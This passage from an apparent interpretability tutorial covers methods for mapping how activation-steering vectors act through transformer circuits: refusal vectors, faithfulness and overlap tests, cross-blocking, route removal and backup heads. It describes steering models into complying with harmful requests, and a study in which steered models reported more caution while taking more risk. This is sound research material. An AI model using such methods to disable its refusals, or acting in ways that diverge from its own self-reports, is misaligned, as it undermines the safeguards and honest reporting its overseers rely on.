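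For each vector, they compared steered and unsteered runs on identical text. The output measure at each position was the score of the steered run's preferred token minus the score of the unsteered run's preferred token. They averaged each connection's score over positions and responses, kept the highest-scoring connections, and discarded any that did not lie on a path from the injection point to the output. The remaining connections form a circuit.

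To check a circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that remains:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(unsteered)] / [m(steered) − m(unsteered)],

where m is the output measure. If steering raises m from −2 to +3 and the circuit alone raises it to +2.25, faithfulness is 4.25/5 = 0.85. In the terms used earlier, this is the retention of the effect when the researcher blocks everything outside the circuit.

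For the difference-of-means vector, roughly a tenth of the connections was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85:

| Model | Connections from the steering layer onwards | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

They also let only the connections outside the circuit carry steered values. Faithfulness was close to zero, even though these were the large majority of connections. The circuit was therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for the effect.

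The circuits for the three vectors were very similar. Cheng and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the size of the smaller circuit. The overlap was consistently about 90% or more when they compared smaller circuits with larger ones. They then tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by steering with one vector while letting only another vector's circuit carry the steered values. Every combination kept most of the steering effect, while random circuits twice as large kept less than 10%.

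They also tested which parts of the attention heads the difference-of-means vector acts through. For each new token, they ran the model without steering on the text so far, saved every head's attention pattern (how strongly it attends to each earlier token), and imposed these patterns on the steered run. This reduced the success of steering by an average of only 8.83% across three models and two sets of prompts, with losses between 3% and 15% in individual cases. Holding the heads' values at their unsteered level instead reduced success by 64%, and removing the vector from the inputs to the MLP blocks reduced it by about 45%. Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLP blocks compute, and much less by changing where the heads attend.

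This is strong evidence that vectors with low cosines can share a route, but it covers one behaviour and one steering layer per model. Cheng and colleagues trained the two learned vectors using examples of the model complying with harmful requests that they produced by steering it with the difference-of-means vector, which may have made the three vectors' effects more alike. They also did not compare the refusal circuits with the circuit of an unrelated steering vector at the same layer. Some of the shared connections might carry the effect of almost any vector added there.

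### Why overlap alone does not show a shared function

Two random sets of 900 connections out of 8,790 would share about 10%, so an overlap of 90% is far above chance. But chance is a weak comparison, because some components are useful for nearly every task. Li and Subramani built circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models. For circuits found with EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The model probably needs these shared components for any task.

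Connections distinguish circuits better than components do. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that most pairs of tasks had an overlap of at least 0.25 for components but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for connections, where overlap is again the number shared divided by the number in either circuit. By this measure, two circuits of equal size that share 90% of their connections have an overlap of 0.82. The refusal circuits are therefore much more alike than the circuits for most unrelated tasks in GPT-2, although a comparison within the same model would be better.

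Two circuits can overlap substantially even though one lacks components that the other's task needs. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems") and for naming the country of a capital city. The component overlap was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, so it had a better chance of containing what the other task needed. Size is a less likely explanation for the refusal results, since the three circuits that Cheng and colleagues exchanged in Llama had 12,000, 13,500 and 16,500 connections.

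A small overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Suppose five heads respond to both v and w, and any three of them are enough for the full effect. A search for the smallest faithful circuit might return heads 1, 2 and 3 for v and heads 3, 4 and 5 for w. The two circuits share only one head, although both vectors act through all five. Testing each circuit on the other vector would reveal the mistake, because each circuit would work for both vectors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar example of majority voting to explain why a faithful set of paths may be far from complete.

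Interchangeability is therefore better evidence of a shared route than overlap is, but it does not show that a shared component does the same thing for both vectors. When a head's attention pattern is fixed, its direct response to a vector v is v multiplied by a fixed matrix, apart from a positive scale that depends on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues identified the tokens that these responses make more likely. For all three vectors in Gemma, head 1 in layer 16 promoted words similar to "forbidden". Head 6 in layer 25 promoted words about harm for two of the vectors, but not for the one trained to make the desired responses more likely.

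A direct test of shared function is to change a component's behaviour and see whether the consequences match in both cases. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to compare the name task with questions about the colour of an object in GPT-2 medium. The circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (78%), but some heads that suppress wrong names in the name task spread their effect over all the colours in the colour task, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. These results are much stronger evidence of a common function than the 78% overlap in heads.

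### The route through the model's own text

Steering can also affect a later token indirectly, by changing the words generated before it. If steering makes the model begin with "I" instead of "Sure", much of the refusal may follow from that one word.

Suppose the unsteered model begins with "Sure" and the steered model with "I". The probability that the next word is "cannot" might be:

| | First word is "Sure" | First word is "I" |
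|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 0.6 |
| Steered | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When the model writes freely, steering raises the probability from 0 to 0.9. If the researcher fixes the first word as "I" in both runs, steering raises it by only 0.3, and if the first word is fixed as "Sure", by 0.1. Changing the first word without steering the second raises the probability by 0.6. The text is a mediator, so holding it fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it. The remaining effect is direct with respect to the text, and its size depends on which text the researcher chose.

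Cheng and colleagues searched for circuits on fixed text, using both steered and unsteered responses. They scored only positions where the steered and unsteered runs preferred different tokens, which were about 40,000 of 154,000 for Gemma's difference-of-means vector. At the other positions, both runs preferred the same token. Some of those tokens would be the same in almost any answer, but others probably follow from a refusal or agreement already in the text. A circuit found this way describes how the vector changes each prediction given the words so far. In the frozen-attention experiment, the model wrote freely, so the 8.83% also includes effects that pass through the text.

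This matters when comparing two vectors because they can differ in how much of their effect passes through the generated text. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for maths problems works mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To". If the text is held fixed, this vector would seem to do little after the first token, even though that token changes the rest of the answer. A researcher can measure the effect through the text separately by giving the unsteered model the opening words of a steered answer and letting it continue.

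Where the researcher adds the vector also affects its route to the output. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four common choices: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, and all tokens. A vector added only at the last prompt token can influence later predictions only when later tokens attend to that position or follow from the text it has changed. The usable strength also depends on position. In that paper, the highest setting for Gemma was 3 when steering every token and 50 when steering only the last prompt token. Researchers should therefore compare two vectors at the same positions, because a difference in position may otherwise look like a difference in mechanism.

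### Heads, connections or features

The components on the map can be too large or too small for the question. Single neurons are more task-specific than whole heads and MLP blocks but vary more between prompts. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's individual circuits made up only 3.9% of a typical circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. But disabling a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's neurons. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

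If two steering vectors, v and w, share heads but not neurons or features, they may use different processes inside the same heads and blocks, or they may use the same process and have unstable neuron-level circuits. To tell these apart, the researcher can split the prompts in half and map v's circuit on each half. If the two maps of v overlap no more than a map of v overlaps with a map of w, the small overlap between v and w is not evidence of separate routes.

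If v reaches a head through its queries and w reaches it through its values, the two maps share no connection into the head. But both vectors change the head's output, which every later component receives. Lists of connections should therefore come with a list of the components they pass through.

Separating a head's inputs can still reveal a real difference between two vectors. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains, a vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, while another method adds a vector only to the queries. A query vector can act only by changing where heads attend, so freezing every attention pattern would remove its whole effect. The refusal vectors lose little of their effect when attention patterns are frozen, so a query vector for refusal would have to first act through a different pathway, though it might join theirs in later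 layers.

Testing heads one at a time, or one layer at a time, can also miss a route spread over many layers. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied how models detect a vector injected into their activations. Disabling the five most important heads in any single layer after the injection changed the detection rate by less than 3%. This result doesn't rule out a role for heads, because heads in other layers may be enough to carry the signal.

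### Choosing where to steer is a different question

Some researchers use concepts from mediation analysis to choose where to intervene. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start with pairs of prompts that call for contrasting answers, such as instructions to plant a flower and to plant a bomb. They run the unsteered model on one prompt, give one attention head the value it has on the other prompt, and measure how much more likely the contrasting answer becomes, scoring the whole long answer as fixed text. They then rank all the heads by this measure and steer the highest-ranked ones.

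This procedure often finds good places to steer. Using a difference of means to induce refusal in Qwen-14B had an average success rate of 0.46 for heads chosen by patching, 0.25 for random heads, and 0.20 for heads chosen by training classifiers on their activations. In OLMo-13B, the heads chosen by classifiers did slightly better than those chosen by patching, with rates of 0.58 and 0.55.

But a head that is a good place to steer may not carry the effect of a particular vector. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues rank heads in every layer by how much of the difference between two prompts they carry. A vector added at layer 15 cannot affect heads in earlier layers during the same forward pass, and a later head may respond strongly to the change of prompt but hardly at all to the vector. Path patching shows which connections carry the effect of a vector that the researcher has already chosen.

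*Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes a method for learning which coordinates of the residual stream to steer. Vectors that used 10% to 30% of the coordinates kept 97% to 100% of a full vector's effect on tasks other than resisting jailbreaks. In the terms used here, these coordinates belong to the treatment, because they are coordinates of the vector itself at the layer where it is added, although the paper calls them mediators. Two vectors could use entirely different coordinates and still act through the same attention heads one layer later.

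### Comparing two directions suspected of separate routes

A researcher who suspects that v and w cause refusal by separate routes should add both vectors at the same layer and token positions, on the same prompts, and at strengths that produce similar effects. If the vectors have to be added at different layers, the maps are comparable only from the later layer onwards. The output measure and the fixed texts should also be the same for both vectors, and the texts should include some answers from each steered model and some from the unsteered one.

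The researcher can then use gradient scores to narrow thousands of connections to a few hundred candidates, and test each candidate exactly by adding the steering effect along that connection to an unsteered run and removing it from a steered one. This gives one circuit each for v and w, chosen to be about the same size. To estimate how much overlap to expect at that layer between vectors with different functions, the researcher also maps a circuit for a vector that controls something unrelated. Mapping v separately on each half of the prompts shows how much overlap to expect when the vector is the same.

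The next step is to exchange the circuits. Invented faithfulness figures illustrate three possible results:

| | v through v's circuit | v through w's circuit | w through w's circuit | w through v's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither circuit works for the other vector | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Both circuits work for both vectors | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Only w's circuit works for both | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

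Cheng and colleagues found the pattern in the middle row for their refusal vectors, and it would be strong evidence against separate routes. In the bottom row, w's circuit contains enough of what v depends on, but w also depends on something outside v's circuit.

Separate routes would produce the top row, but the top row does not prove that the routes are separate. Suppose v's effect depends on heads H and A, and w's effect depends on heads H and B. Neither circuit works for the other vector, because w's circuit lacks A and v's lacks B. Yet returning H to its unsteered value would remove both effects. The researcher therefore has to check the circuits for any overlap, however small, and block v's circuit while steering with w.

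## Blocking one route and steering along both directions

Two circuits can share a component that both effects need even if neither circuit works for the other's vector. A researcher can look for such a component by steering with one vector while blocking the other vector's route, though backup components can make a shared route look like two separate ones. A researcher can also add both vectors at once and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects, but this comparison alone gives little evidence about routes.

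### Steering with one vector while blocking the other's route

Take two vectors u and v that both change an output Y, with S_u and S_v as the sets of mediators that carry their effects. The cross-blocking experiment has six steps for each prompt:

1. Run the model without steering and save Y and the value of every mediator in both sets.
2. Steer with u alone, then with v alone, and record Y each time.
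3. Steer with u while holding S_u at its saved values. This should remove u's effect.
4. Steer with u while holding S_v at its saved values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for v, with the two sets exchanged.
6. Repeat the blocking with other sets of components of the same size in the same layers, as a control.

Each blocked run gives a retention, the fraction of the steering effect that remains. These invented figures show four possible results:

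| | u, with S_u blocked | u, with S_v blocked | v, with S_v blocked | v, with S_u blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Shared route | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| u's route forms part of v's | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Both lists miss most of the route | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Two vectors that both need the same head produce the pattern in the second row, even if neither vector's circuit works for the other. In the bottom row, the cross-blocking figures are as high as for separate routes, but they are little evidence of separate routes because blocking each vector's own set barely reduces its effect.

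Because blocking holds each member of S_v at its unsteered value, step 4 repeats the ordinary steered run if u doesn't move any of them, and retention is exactly 1. A retention below 1 therefore means that u moves something in S_v and that the output depends on it. A retention of 1 is weaker evidence, because another component may have compensated for the blocked ones.

### Self-report and risk-taking

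In related experiments, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the same internal directions control how much risk a model says it would take and how much it actually takes. They used four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B.

They measured behaviour with two tasks from psychology. The model decides how many cards to turn over in one and how many times to pump a balloon in the other, and both carry a risk of loss. They measured self-report with a Big Five personality questionnaire, scored against the typical profile of a risk-taker, and a questionnaire about risky activities such as betting a day's income on a horse race. They read every answer from the probabilities of the answer tokens in a single pass.

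Their nine ways of building a direction fall into four families:

- **Task instructions** (two methods) contrast instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular task.
- **Own choices** (two methods) contrast situations in which the model itself chose more or less risk, with no descriptive text.
- **Risk dispositions** (three methods) contrast descriptions of risk-seeking and cautious people, without mentioning the tasks.
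- **Big Five profiles** (two methods) contrast broad personality descriptions that never mention risk.

The effect of a direction was its swing, the difference between the answer when they added the vector and the answer when they subtracted it. They divided each swing by the standard deviation of the swings from eight random directions, and counted an effect only above 3.5 of these units. The median swings were:

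| Family | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality, 33.4 on risky activities |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Own-choice directions passed the threshold in all 16 behavioural tests. The two families built from descriptions of people passed it in none of their 40 behavioural tests but in 31 of their 40 self-report tests. Stronger steering did not make any of the three families reliably move both behaviour and self-reports. Only 7% of the own-choice directions' effect carried over from one task to the other.

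The task-instruction vector seemed to change both behaviour and self-report, but much of its effect on behaviour came from surface features of the prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such features, including the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and the same instruction with "few cards". After they removed these directions from the vectors, the task-instruction vector kept 32% of its effect on behaviour and the own-choice vector kept 74%. The remaining effect of the task-instruction vector on behaviour did not pass the threshold at any steering strength.

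Since selective effects are compatible with shared components, Kocielnik and colleagues went on to two kinds of removal.

### Removing directions from the vector or from the model

Both kinds of removal use the same formula. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions to be removed, and replace x with

x − (x·q₁)q₁ − (x·q₂)q₂ − …

In direction removal, x is the steering vector, which the researcher edits once before adding it to the residual stream. In route removal, x is the residual stream, which the researcher edits at every layer and token. Direction removal tests whether the effect requires the part of the steering vector that overlaps with the removed directions. Route removal also deletes anything that later components write along those directions.

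Removing the directions tied to one kind of outcome barely reduced the effects on the other. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the self-report families from the vectors, task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and own choices kept 92%. After they removed the own-choice family, task instructions kept 102% of their effect on self-report. Removing the routes reduced the effects much more. Task instructions kept 61% of their effect on behaviour and own choices kept 40%, while risk dispositions kept 38% of their effect on self-report and Big Five profiles kept 32%.

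But these two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different families. The figures of 92% to 102% come from removing families that move the other kind of outcome. The route-removal figures come from removing other families that move the same kind of outcome, one at a time. Matching the removals gives a fairer comparison:

| Effect measured | Family removed | Left after direction removal | Left after route removal |
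|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behaviour | Own choices | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behaviour | Task instructions | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions on self-report | Other self-report families, averaged | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-report | Other self-report families, averaged | 76% | 32% |
| Task instructions on self-report | Own choices | 102% | 29% |

Removing the route weakens the effect more in every row. The bottom row is the most relevant to whether the routes are separate, because own-choice directions barely change self-report. Almost none of the task-instruction vectors' effect on self-report depends on the component they share with the own-choice directions, yet most of that effect disappears when the model cannot use those directions. Kocielnik and colleagues report this dependence but do not interpret it.

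Removing families one at a time can also hide how much they share. Removing one other self-report family at a time from the vectors left 72% of the effect of risk dispositions and 76% of the effect of Big Five profiles, but removing all the others together left only 7% and 33%. Simple geometry can produce this pattern. A vector halfway between two perpendicular directions keeps 71% of its length when we remove either direction and none when we remove both.

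However, the length that remains does not reliably predict the effect that remains, so a small overlap between two vectors can matter a great deal. Removing 5% of the length of a task-instruction vector reduced its effect by 59%. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) similarly reports that removing one direction linked to carrying out the behaviour consistently weakened steering vectors computed from a model's answers.

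### What route removal leaves uncertain

Deleting any part of the stream might do some damage, so Kocielnik and colleagues also removed random directions. Removing the twelve shortcut directions from the model abolished self-report steering (median retention −0.11), while removing twelve random directions left it intact (0.99), so the loss was specific to the shortcut directions.

The evidence for dependence between families is less uniform. On the personality questionnaire, removing a family typically reduced retention by 0.52 more than removing the same number of random directions, although the random removal reduced it at least as much in 6 of 42 cases. On the risky-activities questionnaire, the typical difference was only 0.03.

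Random directions may also be too lenient a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector for a target task with other vectors of the same length. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector and 0.612 to 0.665 for three vectors for other purposes. With only the random vector as a control, the target vector's effect would have looked specific. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.085. These experiments added vectors rather than removing them, but the same concern applies to removal, so a removal experiment should include directions for an unrelated behaviour as well as random ones.

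Kocielnik and colleagues also caution that self-report steering may have collapsed because the model could no longer turn any internal change into a different rating. Some of the shortcut directions concern numbers and rating scales, and removing them also changed the model's unsteered answers. However, they point out that a constant shift in the answers cancels out of a swing, since the removal affects both runs, and that none of the 41 cases they checked had reached the end of the scale.

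A constant shift is not the only way in which removal can interfere. Consider a network with

C = 1,
M = u,
Y = C × M.

Steering with one unit of u raises Y from 0 to 1, while C stays at 1. Deleting C sets it to 0 and removes the steering effect. Blocking C at its unsteered value of 1 leaves the effect unchanged. The effect requires C but does not pass through it, so C is not a mediator. A researcher who relied on deleting C would wrongly place it on u's route.

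One measurement suggests that this happens in real models. The changes that risk-disposition and Big Five vectors caused in the residual stream overlapped with the task-instruction directions about as little as expected by chance. Yet removing the task-instruction directions from the model reduced these vectors' effect on self-report by 58% to 77%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the model uses these directions to convert a steering signal into a different number.

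A small change to the formula would separate the two possibilities. Let h₀ be the stream at the same layer and token in the unsteered run. Instead of deleting everything along the chosen directions, the researcher replaces h with

h − ((h − h₀)·q₁)q₁ − ((h − h₀)·q₂)q₂ − …

This deletes only the change that steering makes along those directions. It has no effect on an unsteered run, so it cannot disrupt how the model normally answers. If the self-report effect of task instructions stayed near 29% under this version, the effect would pass through the own-choice directions. If it returned to nearly 100%, the model would only need those directions to be intact.

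If the two vectors have different outcomes, the researcher would measure the own-choice vector's effect on the card task while blocking the mediators that carry the other vector's effect on the questionnaire, and then do the reverse. Because the prompts differ, the unsteered values must come from the same prompt the researcher is steering on.

### Adding both vectors and comparing with the sum

Joint steering is easier because it needs no access to individual components. The researcher runs the model unsteered, with u, with v, and with both, and calculates

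J = Y(both) − Y(u) − Y(v) + Y(0).

If the effects add, J is zero. It may seem that two separate routes should give zero and a shared route should give something else, but neither is true. In the following networks, all values are zero without steering, and each vector has a strength of one unit:

| Network | Routes | Y with u | Y with v | Y with both | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 = 2u, M2 = 3v, Y = M1 + M2 | Separate | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
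| M1 = 2u, M2 = 3v, Y = min(M1 + M2, 4) | Separate | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| M1 = 2u + 3v, Y = M1 | Shared | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| M1 = 2u + 3v, Y = min(M1, 4) | Shared | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The separate and shared versions give identical results, so no joint experiment at these strengths could tell them apart. Whether the effects add depends on the ceiling of 4. A threshold does the opposite of a ceiling and makes the combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. If Y stays at zero until the total exceeds 4 and then rises one for one, neither vector has an effect alone, but together they raise Y to 1, whether or not the routes are separate.

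Cross-blocking distinguishes the separate networks from the shared ones. Blocking M1 removes u's effect but not v's in the separate networks, and removes both in the shared ones. The ceiling must come after the last listed mediator, or it would be part of both routes.

Joint steering can still reveal an interaction that cross-blocking misses. Suppose M1 = 2u(1 + v), M2 = 3v and Y = M1 + M2. With u alone, Y is 2, and with v alone, it is 3. Blocking M1 removes u's effect and leaves v's unchanged, and blocking M2 does the reverse, so the two vectors meet the definition of separate routes. But with both vectors, Y is 7 instead of 5, because v doubles the response of M1 to u even though v alone has no effect on M1.

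The researcher can find where such an interaction arises by recording the mediators in all four runs. In this network, M1 is 2 when only u is present and 4 when both vectors are present. In the separate network with a ceiling, M1 and M2 have the same values in the joint run as in the single runs, so the interaction must arise after the mediators.

### Joint steering in practice

Kocielnik and colleagues blended a steering direction that changes behaviour with one that changes self-report. When both directions pointed towards more risk or both towards less, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite ways in 77% of cases, compared with 8.5% before the reversal. The models could therefore report more caution while taking more risk.

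This result rules out the possibility that a single shared direction moves both outcomes. If one did, reversing part of the blend would weaken or reverse both effects together, and the outcomes would never move in opposite ways. The two steering directions could still act through shared components, because one head can write a different output for each direction.

The blends also do not test whether the effects add, because Kocielnik and colleagues rescaled every blend. In a blend of fixed length, changing the weights from 0.7 on behaviour and 0.3 on self-report to the reverse cuts the behaviour direction's contribution to 43% of its earlier value. The effects fell further, to 21% on the card task and 13% on the balloon task. An interaction could explain the extra loss, but so could a nonlinear response to dose or their adjustment of each blend's strength. A test of whether the effects add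 has to keep each vector's strength the same in the single and joint runs.

Combining steering vectors often weakens their intended effects. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), traits became less visible in a model's writing as the number of combined vectors grew. With four traits, most methods of combining the vectors either produced no trait expression or moved it in the wrong direction.

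However, a trait can weaken when both vectors are added even if they do not interact. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for a concise tone and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic one. If two unit vectors have a cosine of −0.45 and conciseness is scored by projection onto the first, the concise vector alone raises the score by 1 and the expert vector alone lowers it by 0.45. Together they raise it by 0.55, which is exactly the sum of their separate effects, so J is zero even though the gain in conciseness has nearly halved. To test for an interaction, the researcher must first measure each vector's separate effect on every trait.

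### Backup heads in GPT-2

Backup components are the main reason to be careful with high retention. The best-known examples are in GPT-2 small's name circuit, where three attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the score difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

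The name movers matter more than the small drop suggests. Removing them and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backup heads at their values in the intact model. This lowered the score by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backup heads was compensating for part of the loss.

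Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such dependence with a cross-interaction. For two heads or groups of heads A and B,

loss from removing both = loss from removing A + loss from removing B + cross-interaction.

The cross-interaction between components A and B is the amount by which A's effect grows once B is removed. It concerns what happens when a researcher removes several components together, unlike the interaction between one mediator and its bypass. In one experiment, researchers removed attention heads by replacing their values with those from a prompt with different names. Removing the name movers raised the effect of head 2 in layer 10 from 0.05 to 0.31, a cross-interaction of 0.26. Head 2 in layer 11 changed from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

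But three of the eight backup heads had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so a head's reported role is not enough to show that it will compensate in a new experiment.

The cross-interaction can also be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2's 144 heads into the 26 in the name circuit and the 118 outside it:

| Heads removed | Fall in the score difference |
|---|---|
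| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The two separate losses add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is about −2.52. The other heads raise the score for the correct name by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed. Blocking one vector's whole route may likewise change what the remaining components do, including those that carry the other vector's effect.

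Measuring every interaction is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets of two or more. Gong and colleagues proved that one comparison gives the sum of the interactions between a candidate head and a removed group. The researcher measures the effect of removing the candidate while the group is present, measures it again after removing the group, and takes the difference.

They ranked the heads by how much the size of this effect grew. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the removal does.

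### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many backup components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal releases this opposition. They dispute the usual view that backup components stay dormant until another component fails.

They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these core neurons gradually, from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured the contribution E of individual later components at each step. A component that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while one that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line:

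E(λ) = own contribution + γλ.

Of the 81 testable components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning the component supported the verdict more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

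This is good evidence against a sudden switch for these components, though Ahmad and colleagues chose most of them because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. Under either account, cross-blocking can give a misleadingly high retention. The researcher can find a component that already opposes u by blocking it in an ordinary steered run, which makes u's effect larger. A dormant component is harder to find because it becomes active only after the researcher blocks something else.

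Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a component to zero or to its average changes its signal by a different amount on every prompt. Holding it at its unsteered value avoids this problem because the exact value to restore is available for each prompt.

### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two philosophical cases of causes with backups to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either would have broken it, so the bottle breaks even if we take one rock away. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads as an example of preemption.

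The two cases need different experiments. Let u act on a head A and a second head K. In the overdetermined network, both respond to u and either is enough. In the preempted one, K responds only if A has not:

| Experiment | Overdetermination: A = u, K = u, Y = max(A, K) | Preemption: A = u, K = max(0, u − A), Y = A + K |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 1 | 1 |
| Steered, A blocked | 1 | 1 |
| Steered, K blocked | 1 | 1 |
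| Steered, A and K blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Unsteered, with K at its steered value | 1 | 0 |
| Steered, A blocked, K frozen at its ordinary steered value | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose that v acts only through A. A can carry all of u's effect, and in the preempted network it normally does. Steering with u while blocking v's route still gives a retention of 1 in both networks, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the routes are separate.

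Mueller recommends inserting active values into components as well as removing them. Inserting them reveals K's effect in the overdetermined network but not in the preempted one, where K's ordinary steered value is zero. Freezing K works for preemption because it prevents K from reacting when A is blocked. For overdetermination, the researcher has to block A and K together and compare the result with blocking K alone.

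Preemption is the more pressing concern in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add, so each has a measurable effect.

A cross-blocking experiment can include the check for preemption with little extra work. While steering with u and blocking S_v, the researcher freezes the likely backups at their values from the ordinary run steered with u. If u does not act through S_v, these components already have those values, and freezing them changes nothing. If retention falls, S_v was carrying part of u's effect and the backups were compensating for the block. Gong and colleagues' ranking could identify the likely backups, with blocking used in place of removal.

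### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Blocking S_u removes only u's effect, blocking S_v removes only v's, and the checks for backups change nothing | Separate routes through the listed mediators |
| Each effect falls when the researcher blocks the other vector's route | At least one shared mediator |
| u's effect disappears when S_v is blocked, but v keeps much of its effect when S_u is blocked | Overlapping routes, with v also acting through components that u does not need |
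| Retention stays high until the researcher freezes the backups | A shared mediator that backups had hidden |
| Blocking a vector's own mediators leaves most of its effect | No conclusion, because the list is incomplete or backups are replacing the effect |
| Direction removal costs little, but route removal costs a lot | Vectors with little overlap, and a later dependence that may or may not be a shared mediator |
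| Cross-blocking finds separate routes, but the joint effect differs from the sum | A meeting point after the last listed mediator if every mediator keeps its single-steering value, or one vector altering the other's route if not |
| The joint effect equals the sum, and nobody has blocked anything | Neither shared nor separate routes |

The risk-taking results belong in the sixth row. They are strong evidence that different vectors control self-report and behaviour in these four models, but the 29% figure is a reason to doubt that their routes are fully separate. Restoring unsteered values along the own-choice directions, instead of deleting those directions, would show whether that doubt is justified.

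## Whether steering uses a route the model itself uses

Blocking experiments show which components carry a vector's effect, but not whether those components produce the behaviour without steering. Two vectors could therefore act through separate routes even if the unsteered model has only one route to refusal.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can produce the expected answer through a route that the network never normally uses. Their argument concerns a finer form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation lying along one direction. Let v be a vector of length one, and let a and b be a component's activations on two prompts. Patching from the first prompt into the second replaces b with

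b + (a·v − b·v)v.

This changes the answer only if a·v differs from b·v and movement along v affects the output. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses any direction with both properties. But v can get them from two unrelated directions:

1. Take a disconnected direction, which varies between the prompts but has no effect on anything later in the network.
2. Take a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.
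3. Add the two and scale the sum to length one. The disconnected part makes a·v and b·v differ.
4. The patch moves the activation by this difference along the whole of v, including the dormant part.
5. The dormant part changes the output.

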